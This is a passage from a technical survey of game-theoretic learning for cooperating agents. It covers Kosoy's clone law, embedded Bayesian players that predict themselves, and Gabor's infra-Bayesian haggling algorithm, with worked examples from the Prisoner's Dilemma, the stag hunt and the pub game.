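| Only the first helps | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| Only the second helps | 3.5 | 4.33 |
| Neither helps | 2 | 2 |

With equal weights, both players help and get 4 each. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, only the second helps, and the payoffs are 6 and 1. The role weights thus determine which point on the Pareto frontier the players reach, and Kosoy suggests treating them as a notion of fairness. This notion can be harsh, because once the weight on the first role exceeds 3/5, the second player's payoff drops from 4 to 1, which is less than the 2 it could secure by refusing.

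The agent cannot learn the right weights, because it observes which role it has but not how probable that role was. No single policy suits both sets of weights either. If both players help, the policy falls short by 1/3 under the unequal weights, and if only the second helps, it falls short by 1/2 under the equal ones. A learnable set of hypotheses therefore can't include both versions of the clone law, and the agent's choice has to depend on its prior. A patient agent that gives equal prior probability to weights of 1/2 and 1/2 and to weights of 5/6 and 1/6 behaves as if the weights were their average, 2/3 and 1/3.

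### From exact copies to similar agents

No hypothesis with finitely many states can express the clone law, because its state would have to store Murphy's prediction of the whole policy. In three rounds of a game with two actions per player, a policy has to cover 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 possible histories, so each role has 2²¹ deterministic policies, about two million. This number grows without limit as the game continues. Kosoy leaves open which natural classes of hypotheses contain clone laws and also allow efficient learning.

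The extension to agents that are not exact copies is so far only a research program. To cover different utility functions, Kosoy suggests that each agent receive a description of its own utility function when it starts up. A single shared program then has to specify what to do under every admissible utility function, so the utility function becomes part of the role. (Choosing weights for utilities that have no common scale raises further questions of fairness.)

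Agents with different priors do not share a program even in this sense. Kosoy hopes to define a distance between priors and another between policies, and then prove that similar priors lead to similar policies. Agents who know they are similar should then play nearly Pareto-efficiently. The easiest case is a game like the stag hunt, which has only one Pareto-efficient outcome. Suppose the hunters may have different payoffs but always rank the outcomes the same way. Kosoy argues that they will hunt stag however far apart their priors are, because a policy of hunting stag under all admissible payoffs guarantees that the others do the same.

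### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues obtain cooperation between copies without giving up Bayesian probability. An ordinary Bayesian player has hypotheses about its opponent or its environment. Their "embedded" player has hypotheses about whole universes, each of which predicts the player's own moves as well as its observations. A player's own move can therefore be evidence about the opponent's. If a universe λ has weight w(λ) and gives action a the probability λ(a), then its weight given a is

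w(λ | a) = w(λ) λ(a) / Σ w(λ′) λ′(a)

where the sum runs over all universes λ′. The player calculates these weights for each possible action and picks the action with the highest expected utility. This is a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about, and it recommends defecting even against a copy.

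In their main example, two identical players of this kind repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma but care only about the current round, so threats of punishment are irrelevant. Each gives prior probability α to the other having the same policy as itself. Otherwise it assumes that the two policies are independent draws from some prior over deterministic policies. Let mₖ be the probability that a policy drawn from this prior defects in the first k rounds against an opponent who does the same. Two identical policies produce k rounds of mutual defection with probability mₖ, but two independent ones do so only with probability mₖ². After k such rounds, the probability that the other player is a copy is therefore

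pₖ = α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ)

Cooperating earns 1 more than defecting if the other player is a copy, and 1 less if it isn't. A player therefore cooperates once pₖ exceeds 1/2. Suppose that α is 0.1, m₃ is 0.2 and m₄ is 0.1. The probability of a copy is then 0.1 at the start, 0.36 after three rounds and 0.53 after four, so both players defect for four rounds and cooperate from the fifth round on. If mₖ never fell below 1/9, they would defect forever.

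Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor favors a large α, since a universe with two identical agents takes only about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. But Occam's razor also favors always defecting, which is one of the shortest policies to describe, and this keeps mₖ high.

They also measure the similarity between a policy π and the rest of the universe ν:

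S = log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) w(ν))]

Here w(π, ν) is the joint prior probability of the policy π and the world ν, and w(π) and w(ν) are their separate probabilities. In a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit of description, S is roughly the number of bits saved by describing the two together. If a policy takes 1000 bits to describe, a world containing a near-copy of it also takes 1000, and the two together take 1050, S is about 950. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a prior always includes pairs with arbitrarily high similarity, whatever programming language the descriptions use. The theorem does not show that agents with high similarity will cooperate.

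### Subjective and objective versions of equilibrium

A subjective embedded equilibrium resembles a self-confirming equilibrium, but each player also has beliefs about how the other player's move depends on its own. Two players who cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma are in such an equilibrium if each believes that the other cooperates exactly when it does. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player would gain by defecting if the other's policy stayed fixed. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded players in a repeated game with known payoffs come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, provided that their beliefs contain a grain of truth about the universe they are in, including themselves, and give every finite history positive probability.

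Beliefs about such dependence can also harm a player. Suppose both players in matching pennies always show heads, and the second, who wants a mismatch, believes that if it had shown tails, the first would have shown tails too. The second player then expects 0 from both heads and tails, so it has no reason to switch. This is a subjective embedded equilibrium, although tossing a coin would actually secure the second player an expected payoff of 1/2. Such an equilibrium guarantees a player only what it could secure with a single fixed action, which is 0 in this game.

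In the stricter embedded equilibrium, players judge what the other would have done using a commonly known distribution over possible universes, which describes how they are actually related, for instance as genetic relatives or as copies in self-play. If the players are copies under this distribution, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an embedded equilibrium. If their policies are independent, embedded equilibrium reduces to Nash equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium can't support this cooperation, because a player who disobeys the mediator still expects the other to obey. Meulemans and colleagues prove that play converges close to an approximate embedded equilibrium, but only for players who all start with the same beliefs over universes.

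Subjective embedded equilibrium rules out almost nothing if the players don't know the payoffs, because dogmatic beliefs of the kind Leike and colleagues describe can then make any combination of deterministic policies an equilibrium. In this setting, an ordinary Bayesian can also learn to cooperate with a copy, by coming to believe that its own cooperation causes the copy's. Kosoy's simple learner behaves as if it held the same belief. The belief is wrong about what causes the copy to cooperate, but it predicts the copy's moves perfectly.

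### The Reflective Universal Inductor

To have a grain of truth, the players need a class of universes that includes universes containing players like themselves. Reflective oracles can supply such a class, and Meulemans and colleagues construct an alternative called the Reflective Universal Inductor. They consider all programs that output a sequence of moves and observations bit by bit and may query a certain oracle. Each program gets a prior weight, and the inductor ρ is the weighted mixture of the programs' predictions.

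The oracle resembles a reflective oracle, but it answers questions about ρ instead of individual programs. Given a history, it reports whether ρ assigns a particular next bit a probability above a chosen fraction. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent set of answers exists for this oracle too. ρ can therefore cover universes whose inhabitants use ρ to predict.

In return, each program may consult the oracle only a limited number of times per bit, which rules out exact planning over an infinite future. Players whose planning horizon keeps growing and whose errors shrink to zero still converge to an approximate subjective equilibrium. But Meulemans and colleagues construct a case in which a player who always plans k steps ahead never approaches a best response, even though its prior contains a grain of truth. As with reflective oracles, all players must share the same oracle, and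 it is unknown whether a given prior allows only one such oracle.

### What each approach delivers

The clone law would give exact copies a Pareto-efficient outcome in any game, but nobody has proved that an agent can learn to act on it while also considering a rich set of other hypotheses. The Bayesian approach has convergence theorems, but its players may converge to mutual defection. In both approaches, how well the players do depends on the prior, through the role weights or through α.

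The two approaches also differ on when an agent should decide. The clone law evaluates a policy before the agent knows its role, while an embedded player chooses each action using everything it has seen. In the helping game with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the second player helps under the clone law and gets a payoff of 1. An embedded player who knew the payoffs and was in the second role would refuse, because refusing gives it at least 2, whatever its refusal implies about the other player. Both players helping can still be an embedded equilibrium if each expects that the other will refuse whenever it refuses itself.

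*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes a trainable agent that also predicts itself. A neural network learns to predict actions, observations and rewards in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, starting from 200,000 matches of 100 rounds between random players. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each option, then shifts probability toward the moves with better simulated results. Each training phase adds 20,000 matches and retrains the network on the full dataset, so it can learn to predict the agent's improved play. The agent is close to the embedded player with a fixed planning horizon, but Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to lack a grain of truth, which the theorems assume.

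## The haggling algorithm

Haggling is a proposed way for players who share neither a program nor a prior to cooperate. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (Gabor, 2024) develops it from a draft by Kosoy. Each player starts by aiming for the highest payoff that any of its hypotheses offers, and lowers its demand when the other players' behavior proves that hypothesis wrong. Gabor proves what one such player can secure against arbitrary opponents. The claim that two such players usually reach an efficient outcome rests on informal arguments.

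A player knows its own payoffs but may not know anyone else's. It has a finite set H of hypotheses about the others' behavior, and a prior over H. As before, the value V(h) of a hypothesis is the most that any policy can guarantee if h is true. The player then does the following:

1. List the hypotheses in H that are consistent with everything observed so far.
2. Keep only those with the highest value.
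3. Draw one of these at random, according to the prior.
4. Work out the optimal policy under this hypothesis.
5. Follow that policy until an observation contradicts the hypothesis, then go back to step 1.

The prior only breaks ties. A hypothesis with value 3 and prior probability 0.001 comes before one with value 2 and prior probability 0.9, whereas a Bayesian would weigh the two against each other.

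### Optimism about which hypothesis is true

The algorithm belongs to a family of learning rules called upper confidence bound, or UCB. The basic version, as Kosoy presents it, is for a player who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards between −1 and 1. Over N rounds, it always takes the option with the highest

average reward so far + 2√(ln N / t)

where t is the number of times it has tried that option. With N = 1000, an option that has averaged 0.2 over 25 trials scores 1.25, and one that has averaged 0.5 over 400 trials scores only 0.76. The player takes the first, because it still knows little about it.

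Kosoy's infra-Bayesian version of UCB keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and repeats the best option under that hypothesis until the results are informative enough to shrink the set. The player is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst about everything that hypothesis leaves open. Haggling combines optimism and pessimism in the same way, but its hypotheses can describe opponents who react to past moves. Gabor considers the reliance on UCB the least natural feature of the proposal and hopes a more general condition on learners can replace it.

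*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) had already studied a very similar agent whose hypotheses are complete, deterministic environments. Among the environments consistent with its history, the agent picks the one that offers the highest reward, and acts optimally for it until an observation contradicts it. If there are finitely many environments, the contradictions eventually stop. From then on, the agent gets exactly the reward its chosen environment offers, which is at least as much as the true environment offers, because the true environment was also among the candidates.

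Their bound on the number of mistakes is simple too. With ten environments, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9, the agent's expected future reward is within 0.1 of the best achievable in all but at most 460 rounds. (The most it could hope for is a discounted total of 10.)

This result requires realizability and, like the guarantee for Thompson sampling, ignores any opportunities the agent has destroyed by experimenting. Gabor needs only a true partial hypothesis and counts the payoff from the first round onward, but has to restrict the hypotheses.

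### Hypotheses as finite-state machines

Gabor uses regular decision processes (RDPs), which Ronen Brafman and Giuseppe De Giacomo introduced in 2019, as a player's hypotheses about the others. In an RDP, what happens next can depend on the entire history, but only through the state of a machine with finitely many states. Simpler hypotheses, in which the others always make the same move, would leave out anyone who reacts, while there are far too many functions from histories to moves to consider them all.

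Ronca and De Giacomo (2021), in *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, give the example of an agent that crosses a grid of two rows and m columns. An enemy waits in one of the two cells of each column. Each enemy has two possible probabilities of being in the first row, and every collision switches all the enemies from one to the other. Old collisions therefore still matter, but the agent only has to remember its column and which probabilities currently apply. A machine with 2m states can keep track of both. If the agent knows this machine, it can treat the machine's state as part of what it observes. The problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process, where only the current state matters, and standard methods can solve it.

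Formally, an RDP has finite sets of states, actions and observations, a starting state s₀, and two rules. The rule T(s, a, o) gives the next state after action a and observation o in state s. The rule B(s, a) describes the next observation, and it differs among three kinds of process:

| | B(s, a) |
|---|---|
| RDP | A probability distribution over observations |
| Infra-RDP | A credal set of such distributions |
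| Sharp infra-RDP | A set of possible observations, without probabilities |

Gabor's algorithm uses only sharp infra-RDPs. A single observation outside the permitted set refutes such a hypothesis, so the player needs no statistical test. For example, the following table compares tit-for-tat with the earlier hypothesis that the opponent answers cooperation with cooperation and may otherwise do anything.

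| Player's last move | Tit-for-tat | Partial hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Cooperate | Either move |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Defect | Defect | Either move |

Each needs only two states, because two of the three rows lead to the same behavior.

The value of a sharp infra-RDP follows from an equation for each state:

V(s) = max min [(1 − γ) r(a, o) + γ V(T(s, a, o))]

Here r(a, o) is the player's payoff, the maximum is over actions a, and the minimum is over the observations o that B(s, a) permits. At each step the player picks the best action, Murphy responds with the worst permitted observation, and the process moves to the next state. The value of the hypothesis is V(s₀), and the maximizing actions form a policy that depends only on the current state.

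### The hypothesis that nothing can refute

Every player's set includes the earlier hypothesis that the others may do anything, which Gabor writes as ⊤ (read "top"). This hypothesis has only one state, and no observation can refute it, so the list in step 1 is never empty. Its value is the most that a single fixed action can guarantee, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The hypothesis ⊤ also shows why the player has to start with high demands. A player who began with ⊤ would defect forever, because nothing would force it to try something else. Since the algorithm works downward, the player turns to ⊤ only after ruling out every hypothesis with a higher value, and never tries one with a lower value.

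### Why every hypothesis must allow a fresh start

Testing an ambitious hypothesis can make the payoff expected under a more modest one unattainable. Suppose a player considers both "my opponent always cooperates" and "my opponent plays grim trigger", and the second is true. If the player defects to test the first, it can no longer get the 2 per round it could have got by cooperating.

Gabor therefore requires every hypothesis to be resettable: from any state, the player must have a policy that is sure to return the process to its starting state. Tit-for-tat is resettable because it cooperates again after the player cooperates once, but grim trigger isn't, because it never cooperates again after the player defects. Gabor notes that weaker conditions would be enough.

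The return never takes more rounds than the hypothesis has states. If it could take longer, some state would repeat on the way, and the same observations could then keep the player in a loop forever. Experimenting with other hypotheses can therefore delay the benefits of a true one by only a limited number of rounds.

### Password hypotheses

Suppose a player's only cooperative hypothesis is "my opponent cooperates from now on, as long as I do". If the opponent is also learning, it may defect in the next round because it is still testing its own hypotheses. The player then discards the hypothesis for good and falls back on ⊤, even if the opponent would have cooperated ten rounds later.

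A password hypothesis says that the others will keep to a favorable pattern once the player has made a certain sequence of moves. With the password "defect, cooperate, cooperate" and mutual cooperation as the pattern, the machine looks like this:

| State | Required move | Others' possible responses to it | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Defect | Any | One move entered |
| One move entered | Cooperate | Any | Two moves entered |
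| Two moves entered | Cooperate | Any | Unlocked |
| Unlocked | Cooperate | Cooperate | Unlocked |

After any other move, the others may respond in any way and the machine returns to the start, so every password hypothesis is resettable. The pattern can also be a longer loop, such as one where the player alternates between defecting and cooperating while the others always cooperate. Games with several efficient outcomes need such loops.

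The opponent doesn't have to know or recognize the password. The hypothesis is a guess that the opponent will be ready to cooperate by the time the player finishes entering the password. Until then, nothing the opponent does can refute it. If the guess fails, the player can try another password. A game with two actions has 2,046 passwords of one to ten moves, so the player has that many chances to start cooperating with an opponent who isn't ready yet. The hope is that players give enough prior weight to hypotheses of this kind.

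The algorithm as written differs slightly from this idea. With γ = 0.99, the hypothesis in the table has a value of 1.95, while the one with the single-move password "cooperate" has 1.98, because Murphy has less time to do damage. Such differences break most ties, so the player would try its passwords in a largely fixed order. Gabor's informal arguments assume that the player chooses among them at random, which makes sense if it ranks hypotheses by their values in the limit as γ approaches 1, where all passwords that lead to the same pattern are equally good.

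### A run against tit-for-tat

Take a player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.99 and four hypotheses about its opponent:

| Label | Hypothesis | Best policy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushover | Always cooperates | Always defect | 3 |
| Lenient | After I cooperate once, keeps cooperating while I alternate between defection and cooperation | Cooperate, then alternate | 2.48 |
| Reciprocal | Answers cooperation with cooperation, may otherwise do anything | Always cooperate | 1.98 |
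| ⊤ | May do anything | Always defect | 1 |

No two values are equal, so the prior plays no role. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, the game goes as follows:

| Round | Current hypothesis | Player | Tit-for-tat | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pushover | Defect | Cooperate | 3 |
| 2 | Pushover | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| 3 | Lenient | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| 4 | Lenient | Defect | Cooperate | 3 |
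| 5 | Lenient | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| 6 onward | Reciprocal | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |

The opponent's defection in round 2 refutes Pushover. Its defection in round 3 is consistent with Lenient, which doesn't restrict the opponent while the player is entering its password. The defection in round 5 breaks the pattern Lenient predicts, so the player moves on to Reciprocal, which is true of tit-for-tat. The player earned 7 in total over the five rounds of testing, compared with 10 for cooperating from the start. Its utility over the whole game is about 1.97.

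Against grim trigger, the same player does much worse. Its defection in round 1 sets off the punishment. Pushover is refuted in round 2, and the opponent's continued defection in round 4 refutes both Lenient and Reciprocal. The player is left with ⊤ and gets 1 per round for the rest of the game, although cooperating from the start would have earned 2 per round. Resettability only ensures that, under each of the player's hypotheses, the player's experiments can't make the payoff expected under that hypothesis permanently unattainable. It doesn't protect the player from opponents like grim trigger.

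### What a single haggler is guaranteed

Gabor's Proposition 1 states that, as γ approaches 1, the player's utility reaches at least the limiting value of any true hypothesis in its set. This holds for every hypothesis with positive prior weight and against the worst opponent that the hypothesis permits. The proof gives an explicit bound. Let |H| be the number of hypotheses, N the largest number of states in any of them, and R the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. If h is true, the player's utility is at least

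V(h) − 3(1 − γ)|H|N²R

The proof starts from the fact that nothing ever refutes h, so h is on the list every time the player chooses. Every hypothesis the player tries therefore has a value of at least V(h). The player can discard each false hypothesis only once, so after finitely many refutations it settles on one for good. This final hypothesis may be false, but the opponent never contradicts it. From then on, the player gets at least the final hypothesis's value, apart from a possible loss while returning to the starting state.

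The harder part concerns the rounds spent on hypotheses that later fail. There can be millions of these rounds, because an opponent may conform to a false hypothesis for a very long time. During that time, the opponent could treat the player badly in ways the hypothesis permits, then violate the hypothesis before having to treat the player well.

To rule this out, Gabor divides the rounds spent on each failed hypothesis into cycles and paths. The first cycle starts when the player adopts the hypothesis and ends the last time the machine is in that same state before the refutation. The next cycle starts from the state that follows and is found the same way, and this repeats until the refutation. Each cycle starts in a different state, because no state can return after its last occurrence, so a hypothesis with N states produces at most N cycles. The few rounds that connect the cycles are the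 paths.

During a cycle, the player can't do much worse than the hypothesis's value. The player's policy depends only on the state, so an opponent could repeat the cycle forever and the player would repeat its moves too, which is consistent with the hypothesis. If the player's payoff in the cycle were much lower than the value, Murphy could use this repetition to hold the player below the amount its policy guarantees, which is a contradiction. The comparison isn't exact, because a cycle may not begin in the starting state, but resettability limits the difference to about N rounds' worth of payoff.

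The remaining loss comes from the paths and the rounds in which refutations happen. There are at most N + 1 of these for each hypothesis, and each adds at most R to the loss. The total loss therefore goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

The bound is very loose. In the run against tit-for-tat, |H| is 4, N is 3 and R is 3, so the bound allows a shortfall of 3.24, which is more than the highest payoff in the game. The actual shortfall from the value of Reciprocal was about 0.01.

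### Larger sets of hypotheses

Proposition 1 requires a finite set, but there are infinitely many sharp infra-RDPs. Proposition 2 deals with this by letting more patient players consider more hypotheses. The sharp infra-RDPs can be arranged in a list h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. For each j, Proposition 1 supplies a threshold below 1 such that a player whose γ exceeds it, and who uses only the first j hypotheses, falls at most 1/j short of the value of any true one among them. A player with a given γ uses the longest initial part of the list whose threshold it meets. Since every threshold is below 1, each hypothesis is eventually included as γ approaches 1, and the permitted shortfall shrinks to zero. (Proposition 2 speaks of all sharp infra-RDPs, but its proof depends on Proposition 1, so the list should contain only resettable ones.)

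Under the bound from Proposition 1, this could take a lot of patience. For ten hypotheses with at most five states each, in a game where R is 3, the bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 1/10 only if γ is at least about 0.99996. If the hypotheses are ⊤ and all 2,046 passwords of up to ten moves, each leading to mutual cooperation, the same guarantee requires 1 − γ to be below about 1 in 22 million. A real player might need far less patience, but Gabor proves no tighter bound, and the number of passwords doubles with each additional move.

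A player must also know its γ in advance, because the set of hypotheses depends on it. Gabor would prefer a single policy that gradually adds hypotheses during play and does well for every γ close to 1, but leaves open whether the algorithm can be modified to provide one.

### Opponents and players who randomize

Sharp infra-RDPs cannot express that something is unlikely. Suppose an opponent in the stag hunt hunts stag with probability 0.9 in every round. The player would average 1.8 per round by always hunting stag. But any hypothesis that gives the player a reason to hunt stag must exclude the opponent hunting hare in some rounds, and the opponent will eventually hunt hare in one of those rounds and falsify the hypothesis. The player therefore ends up hunting hare and earning 1 per round.

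With general infra-RDPs, the player could use the hypothesis that the opponent hunts stag with probability at least 0.8. But no finite record strictly contradicts this hypothesis, so the player would need a statistical test to decide when to drop it. Sunehag and Hutter solve this problem for complete environments with probabilities. Their agent discards an environment when the observations' probability under that environment falls below a fixed fraction z of their highest probability under any candidate. If the true environment is one of m candidates, the agent has a probability of at least 1 − z(m − 1) of eventually staying within any chosen distance of optimal behavior. With 11 candidates and z = 0.001, this probability is at least 0.99. The agent must also reconsider its choice of environment in every round, because new data can make another environment look more rewarding without ruling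 out the current one. Gabor leaves the corresponding extension of haggling to future work.

The player doesn't randomize either, except when it draws a hypothesis in step 3. The value of ⊤ in matching pennies is therefore 0, although tossing a coin would guarantee an average payoff of 1/2.

Letting the player toss coins would not be enough to fix this. In Gabor's definitions, Murphy responds to the action the player actually takes, so it would see how the coin landed before choosing its move. Kosoy's bandit framework avoids the problem by treating each way of randomizing as a separate option. The adversary may know that the player will toss a fair coin, but it has to choose heads or tails before the coin lands. If haggling adopted this order of moves, ⊤ would guarantee 1/2 in matching pennies.

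## Where haggling leads

Proposition 1 covers a single haggler facing any opponent. If all the players haggle, their play must eventually repeat. As in the proof of Proposition 1, each player eventually settles on one hypothesis for good, and from then on its moves depend only on the state of that hypothesis's machine. If two players end up with machines of three and four states, there are 12 combinations of states, and each combination determines both moves and therefore the next combination. Some combination must recur within 12 rounds, after which the players repeat the same sequence of moves forever. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* calls this a stable cycle.

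The same counting limits how long two hagglers can take. If their machines have at most N states each, their play starts to repeat after at most N² rounds without a refutation, and then no refutation will ever come. Unlike an arbitrary opponent, another haggler with N = 20 must violate a false hypothesis within 400 rounds, or it never will.

A player's demand is the average payoff that its current hypothesis guarantees in the long run. In a stable cycle, every player gets at least its demand, because nothing contradicts its hypothesis. The players' guaranteed payoffs therefore depend on how far their demands fall before they find hypotheses that their combined play does not contradict.

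### Meeting by chance in the stag hunt

Gabor's first conjecture concerns games with only one Pareto-efficient outcome, such as the stag hunt. That outcome gives every player its highest possible payoff, so the players have no conflict of interest and only need to start cooperating at the same time. The conjecture assumes that no hypothesis has more than N states, that password hypotheses keep at least a share α of each player's prior however large N becomes, and that passwords vary enough in length. The probability that the players reach the efficient outcome should then approach 1 as N grows.

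A counting argument supports this. A player draws a password hypothesis with probability at least α each time it needs a new hypothesis, so it should try a new password about every N/α rounds. We can divide time into windows of that length and record where in each window each player first finishes entering a password. If two hunters finish in the same round, both hunt stag from then on, and each sees exactly what its hypothesis predicts. With N = 20 and α = 1/2, a window has 40 rounds, so there are 40² = 1,600 possible pairs of positions. A machine with 20 states can store passwords of up to 19 moves, of which there are about a million. If the positions vary randomly, the hunters should finish in the same round long before they run out of passwords.

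The window length in this argument is a guess. A false hypothesis that isn't a password could delay a player for up to N² rounds. But even windows of N²/α = 800 rounds give only 640,000 pairs of positions, and as N grows, the number of passwords doubles with each additional state, much faster than the number of positions grows. The hunters also don't have to finish in the same round. If one finishes two rounds before the other, and the other's last two password moves happen to be "stag", the first hunter's hypothesis survives those two rounds.

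The share α is a weaker point, because the conjecture fixes it only at the start. If a few short passwords carry most of the weight on passwords, the share may drop well below α once those have failed. The positions also aren't independent random walks, since each hunter's moves decide when the other needs a new hypothesis.

With the algorithm exactly as written, players need no luck to cooperate in the basic stag hunt. The hypothesis "the other hunts stag as long as I do" has a value of exactly 2 at any γ, which is the highest payoff in the game, while any password loses the player a little payoff during its entry. Two hunters who both have the stag hypothesis therefore start with it, hunt stag in the first round and never stop. Passwords matter if players rank hypotheses by their limiting values, so that all passwords tie, or if the players are not synchronized, for instance because one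 started earlier. In games with conflicting interests, players are usually not synchronized.

### Falling demands in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The player that earlier faced tit-for-tat had four hypotheses: Pushover (the opponent always cooperates), Lenient (the opponent tolerates alternating defection), Reciprocal (the opponent answers cooperation with cooperation) and ⊤. Two copies of this player do badly against each other. Both defect in round 1, which refutes Pushover. Both cooperate in round 2 to test Lenient. In round 3 each defects while expecting the other to cooperate, and the other's defection refutes Lenient. It also refutes Reciprocal, which neither player has used yet, because each cooperated in round 2. Only ⊤ is left, and both players defect forever.

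Now give both players the earlier password hypothesis with the password "defect, cooperate, cooperate". Its value of 1.95 puts it between Reciprocal and ⊤.

| Round | Hypothesis of both players | Move of both players | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pushover | Defect | 1 |
| 2 | Lenient | Cooperate | 2 |
| 3 | Lenient | Defect | 1 |
| 4 | Password | Defect | 1 |
| 5 | Password | Cooperate | 2 |
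| 6 | Password | Cooperate | 2 |
| 7 onward | Password (unlocked) | Cooperate | 2 |

The password hypothesis survives the first three rounds because neither player has completed the password yet. In this example, the players complete it in the same round only because they are copies of each other.

Players who differ lower their demands at different speeds. The prior itself only breaks ties, so the speed depends mostly on how many hypotheses a player has at each level of demand and how long each takes to fail. Both begin by demanding 3. Demands x and y can both be met, given a suitable pattern of play, only if

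x/2 + y ≤ 3 and x + y/2 ≤ 3

The efficient outcomes lie on the edge of this region, which runs from (0, 3) through (2, 2) to (3, 0). No demand falls below 1, because nothing refutes ⊤. Gabor sketches three paths from (3, 3):

- If the players are similar, both demands reach 2 at about the same time, and the players end up cooperating in nearly every round.
- If the first player has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses, they meet somewhere between (2, 2) and (0, 3). For example, the first player's demand may be 1.6 when the second's is 2.2. Both cooperate in four rounds out of five, and only the second defects in the fifth.
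- If the first player has far fewer ambitious hypotheses, its demand drops to 1 while the second still wants more than 2.5. The first player may then accept a pattern in which it always cooperates and the other does so every second round, for payoffs of 1 and 2.5. More probably it settles on ⊤, which is simple and irrefutable. It then defects forever, and the second player eventually does the same.

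Compatible demands don't guarantee a stable cycle. By the time the players reach them, they may have lost many of the hypotheses they need, as the two copies lost Reciprocal. In 1,000 rounds of random moves, a player would enter any given four-move password about 33 times by accident. It loses the hypothesis the first time it follows the password with the pattern's next move and the other player doesn't respond as predicted. The chance of entering a given twenty-move password in those rounds is only about 1 in 2,000, so hypotheses with long passwords mostly survive. Gabor also suggests relaxed password hypotheses, which allow small departures from the final pattern that don't change its value.

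Unequal outcomes require more coordination. Players who aim for constant cooperation only have to finish their passwords together. To get payoffs of 1.6 and 2.2, they must also aim for the same five-round loop and be at the same point in it. If they finish together at random points in the loop, the chance that those points match is one in five.

### The two-player conjecture

Gabor's second conjecture is that every stable cycle between two hagglers either is close to Pareto-efficient or gives one player only its minimax payoff, which is what its safest strategy secures, while the other plays a best response to that strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second kind is mutual defection. The outcome with payoffs of 1 and 2.5 is of the first kind because it is efficient, although the first player gains nothing from it.

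The conjecture can't hold for every choice of hypotheses. Suppose each player's only hypotheses are ⊤ and "the other alternates between cooperation and defection, in step with me, as long as I do". The second has a limiting value of 1.5, so both players try it first and find it confirmed in every round. They get 1.5 each forever, which is neither efficient nor the minimax payoff. A precise version of the conjecture would have to require a rich enough set of hypotheses at every level of demand and ensure that enough of them survive until the players reach that level.

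### Pubs and Schelling points

In the pub game, a version of the battle of the sexes, two friends prefer different pubs. Suppose each friend gets 3 for company in their preferred pub, 2 for company in the other, 1 for sitting alone in their preferred pub and 0 for sitting alone in the other. Gabor expects two hagglers to divide their evenings between the pubs. Similar friends might alternate, averaging 2.5 each.

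Here the outcome is still efficient when one player is stubborn. If one friend always goes to the same preferred pub, the other's more ambitious hypotheses fail until it concludes that its friend will always be there. It then joins, and the stubborn friend gets 3 while the other gets 2. If both insisted on their own pubs, they would get 1 each.

Alternating every evening and alternating every week give the friends the same average payoffs, so their demands alone don't determine which pattern they settle on. Gabor connects this choice to Schelling points, which are options that people pick because they stand out. If three people win a prize for independently putting the letters A, B and C in the same order, most choose ABC. Similarly, hagglers whose priors favor simple hypotheses are more likely to settle on simple patterns. This helps them coordinate only to the extent that they agree on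 what is simple, which depends on the language they use to describe hypotheses.

### What the players believe in a stable cycle

Suppose one player enters "defect, cooperate, cooperate", the other enters "cooperate, defect, cooperate", and both cooperate from then on. Neither player recognized the other's password, and any other password that ended in the same round would have worked just as well. But each player now has a hypothesis in which its own password unlocked the other's cooperation.

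As in a self-confirming equilibrium, the players are wrong only about things that never happen. Each haggler believes that if it defected, it could restore cooperation by entering its password again. But a single defection would refute the other player's hypothesis, and that player would move on to a new one. Defecting has a lower worst-case value than cooperating, so neither player tries it and neither discovers its mistake.

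As with other infra-Bayesian learners, players can receive equilibrium payoffs without following equilibrium policies. A player who understood the other's haggling algorithm might earn more by changing its own.

*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) describes a related gap between agreement and equilibrium in simpler learners. Two programs take turns proposing one of two options, and each learns from its payoffs which proposals and responses to favor. The paper reconstructs the rules that each pair has learned and checks whether either program could gain by departing from its rule after any history, including histories that hardly ever occur. Pairs can agree frequently and still fail this check, because they rarely test the rules that would apply after a disagreement. A failed check means that at least one program could gain by departing after some history, but it doesn't measure how likely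 the agreement is to collapse.

### The advantage of conceding slowly

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the player with more ambitious hypotheses gets the better deal, so a haggler's designer has a reason to give it more of them. Suppose the first player's demand falls steadily from 3 to 1 over 2,000 rounds, the second player's falls at some fraction of that speed, and they settle as soon as their demands are compatible.

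| Second player's speed | First player gets | Second player gets | Rounds until agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Half | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1,500 |
| A quarter | 1 | 2.5 | 2,000 |
| Less than a quarter | Probably 1 | Probably 1 | Probably none |

The second player gains by slowing down, but only to a quarter of the first player's speed. Below that speed, the first player reaches ⊤ before the demands meet, and both lose. A designer who doesn't know the other player's speed has to weigh a better deal against this risk.

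If both designers slow their players equally, the players still get 2 each, but later. With γ = 0.9999, haggling for 1,000 rounds takes up about 10% of a player's discounted future. If both concede ten times more slowly, haggling takes up 63% of it. Each designer would still like their player to be a little slower than the other's, so nothing in the algorithm stops this escalation before haggling takes up much of the players' future. Gabor takes the priors as given and doesn't ask which ones designers would choose.

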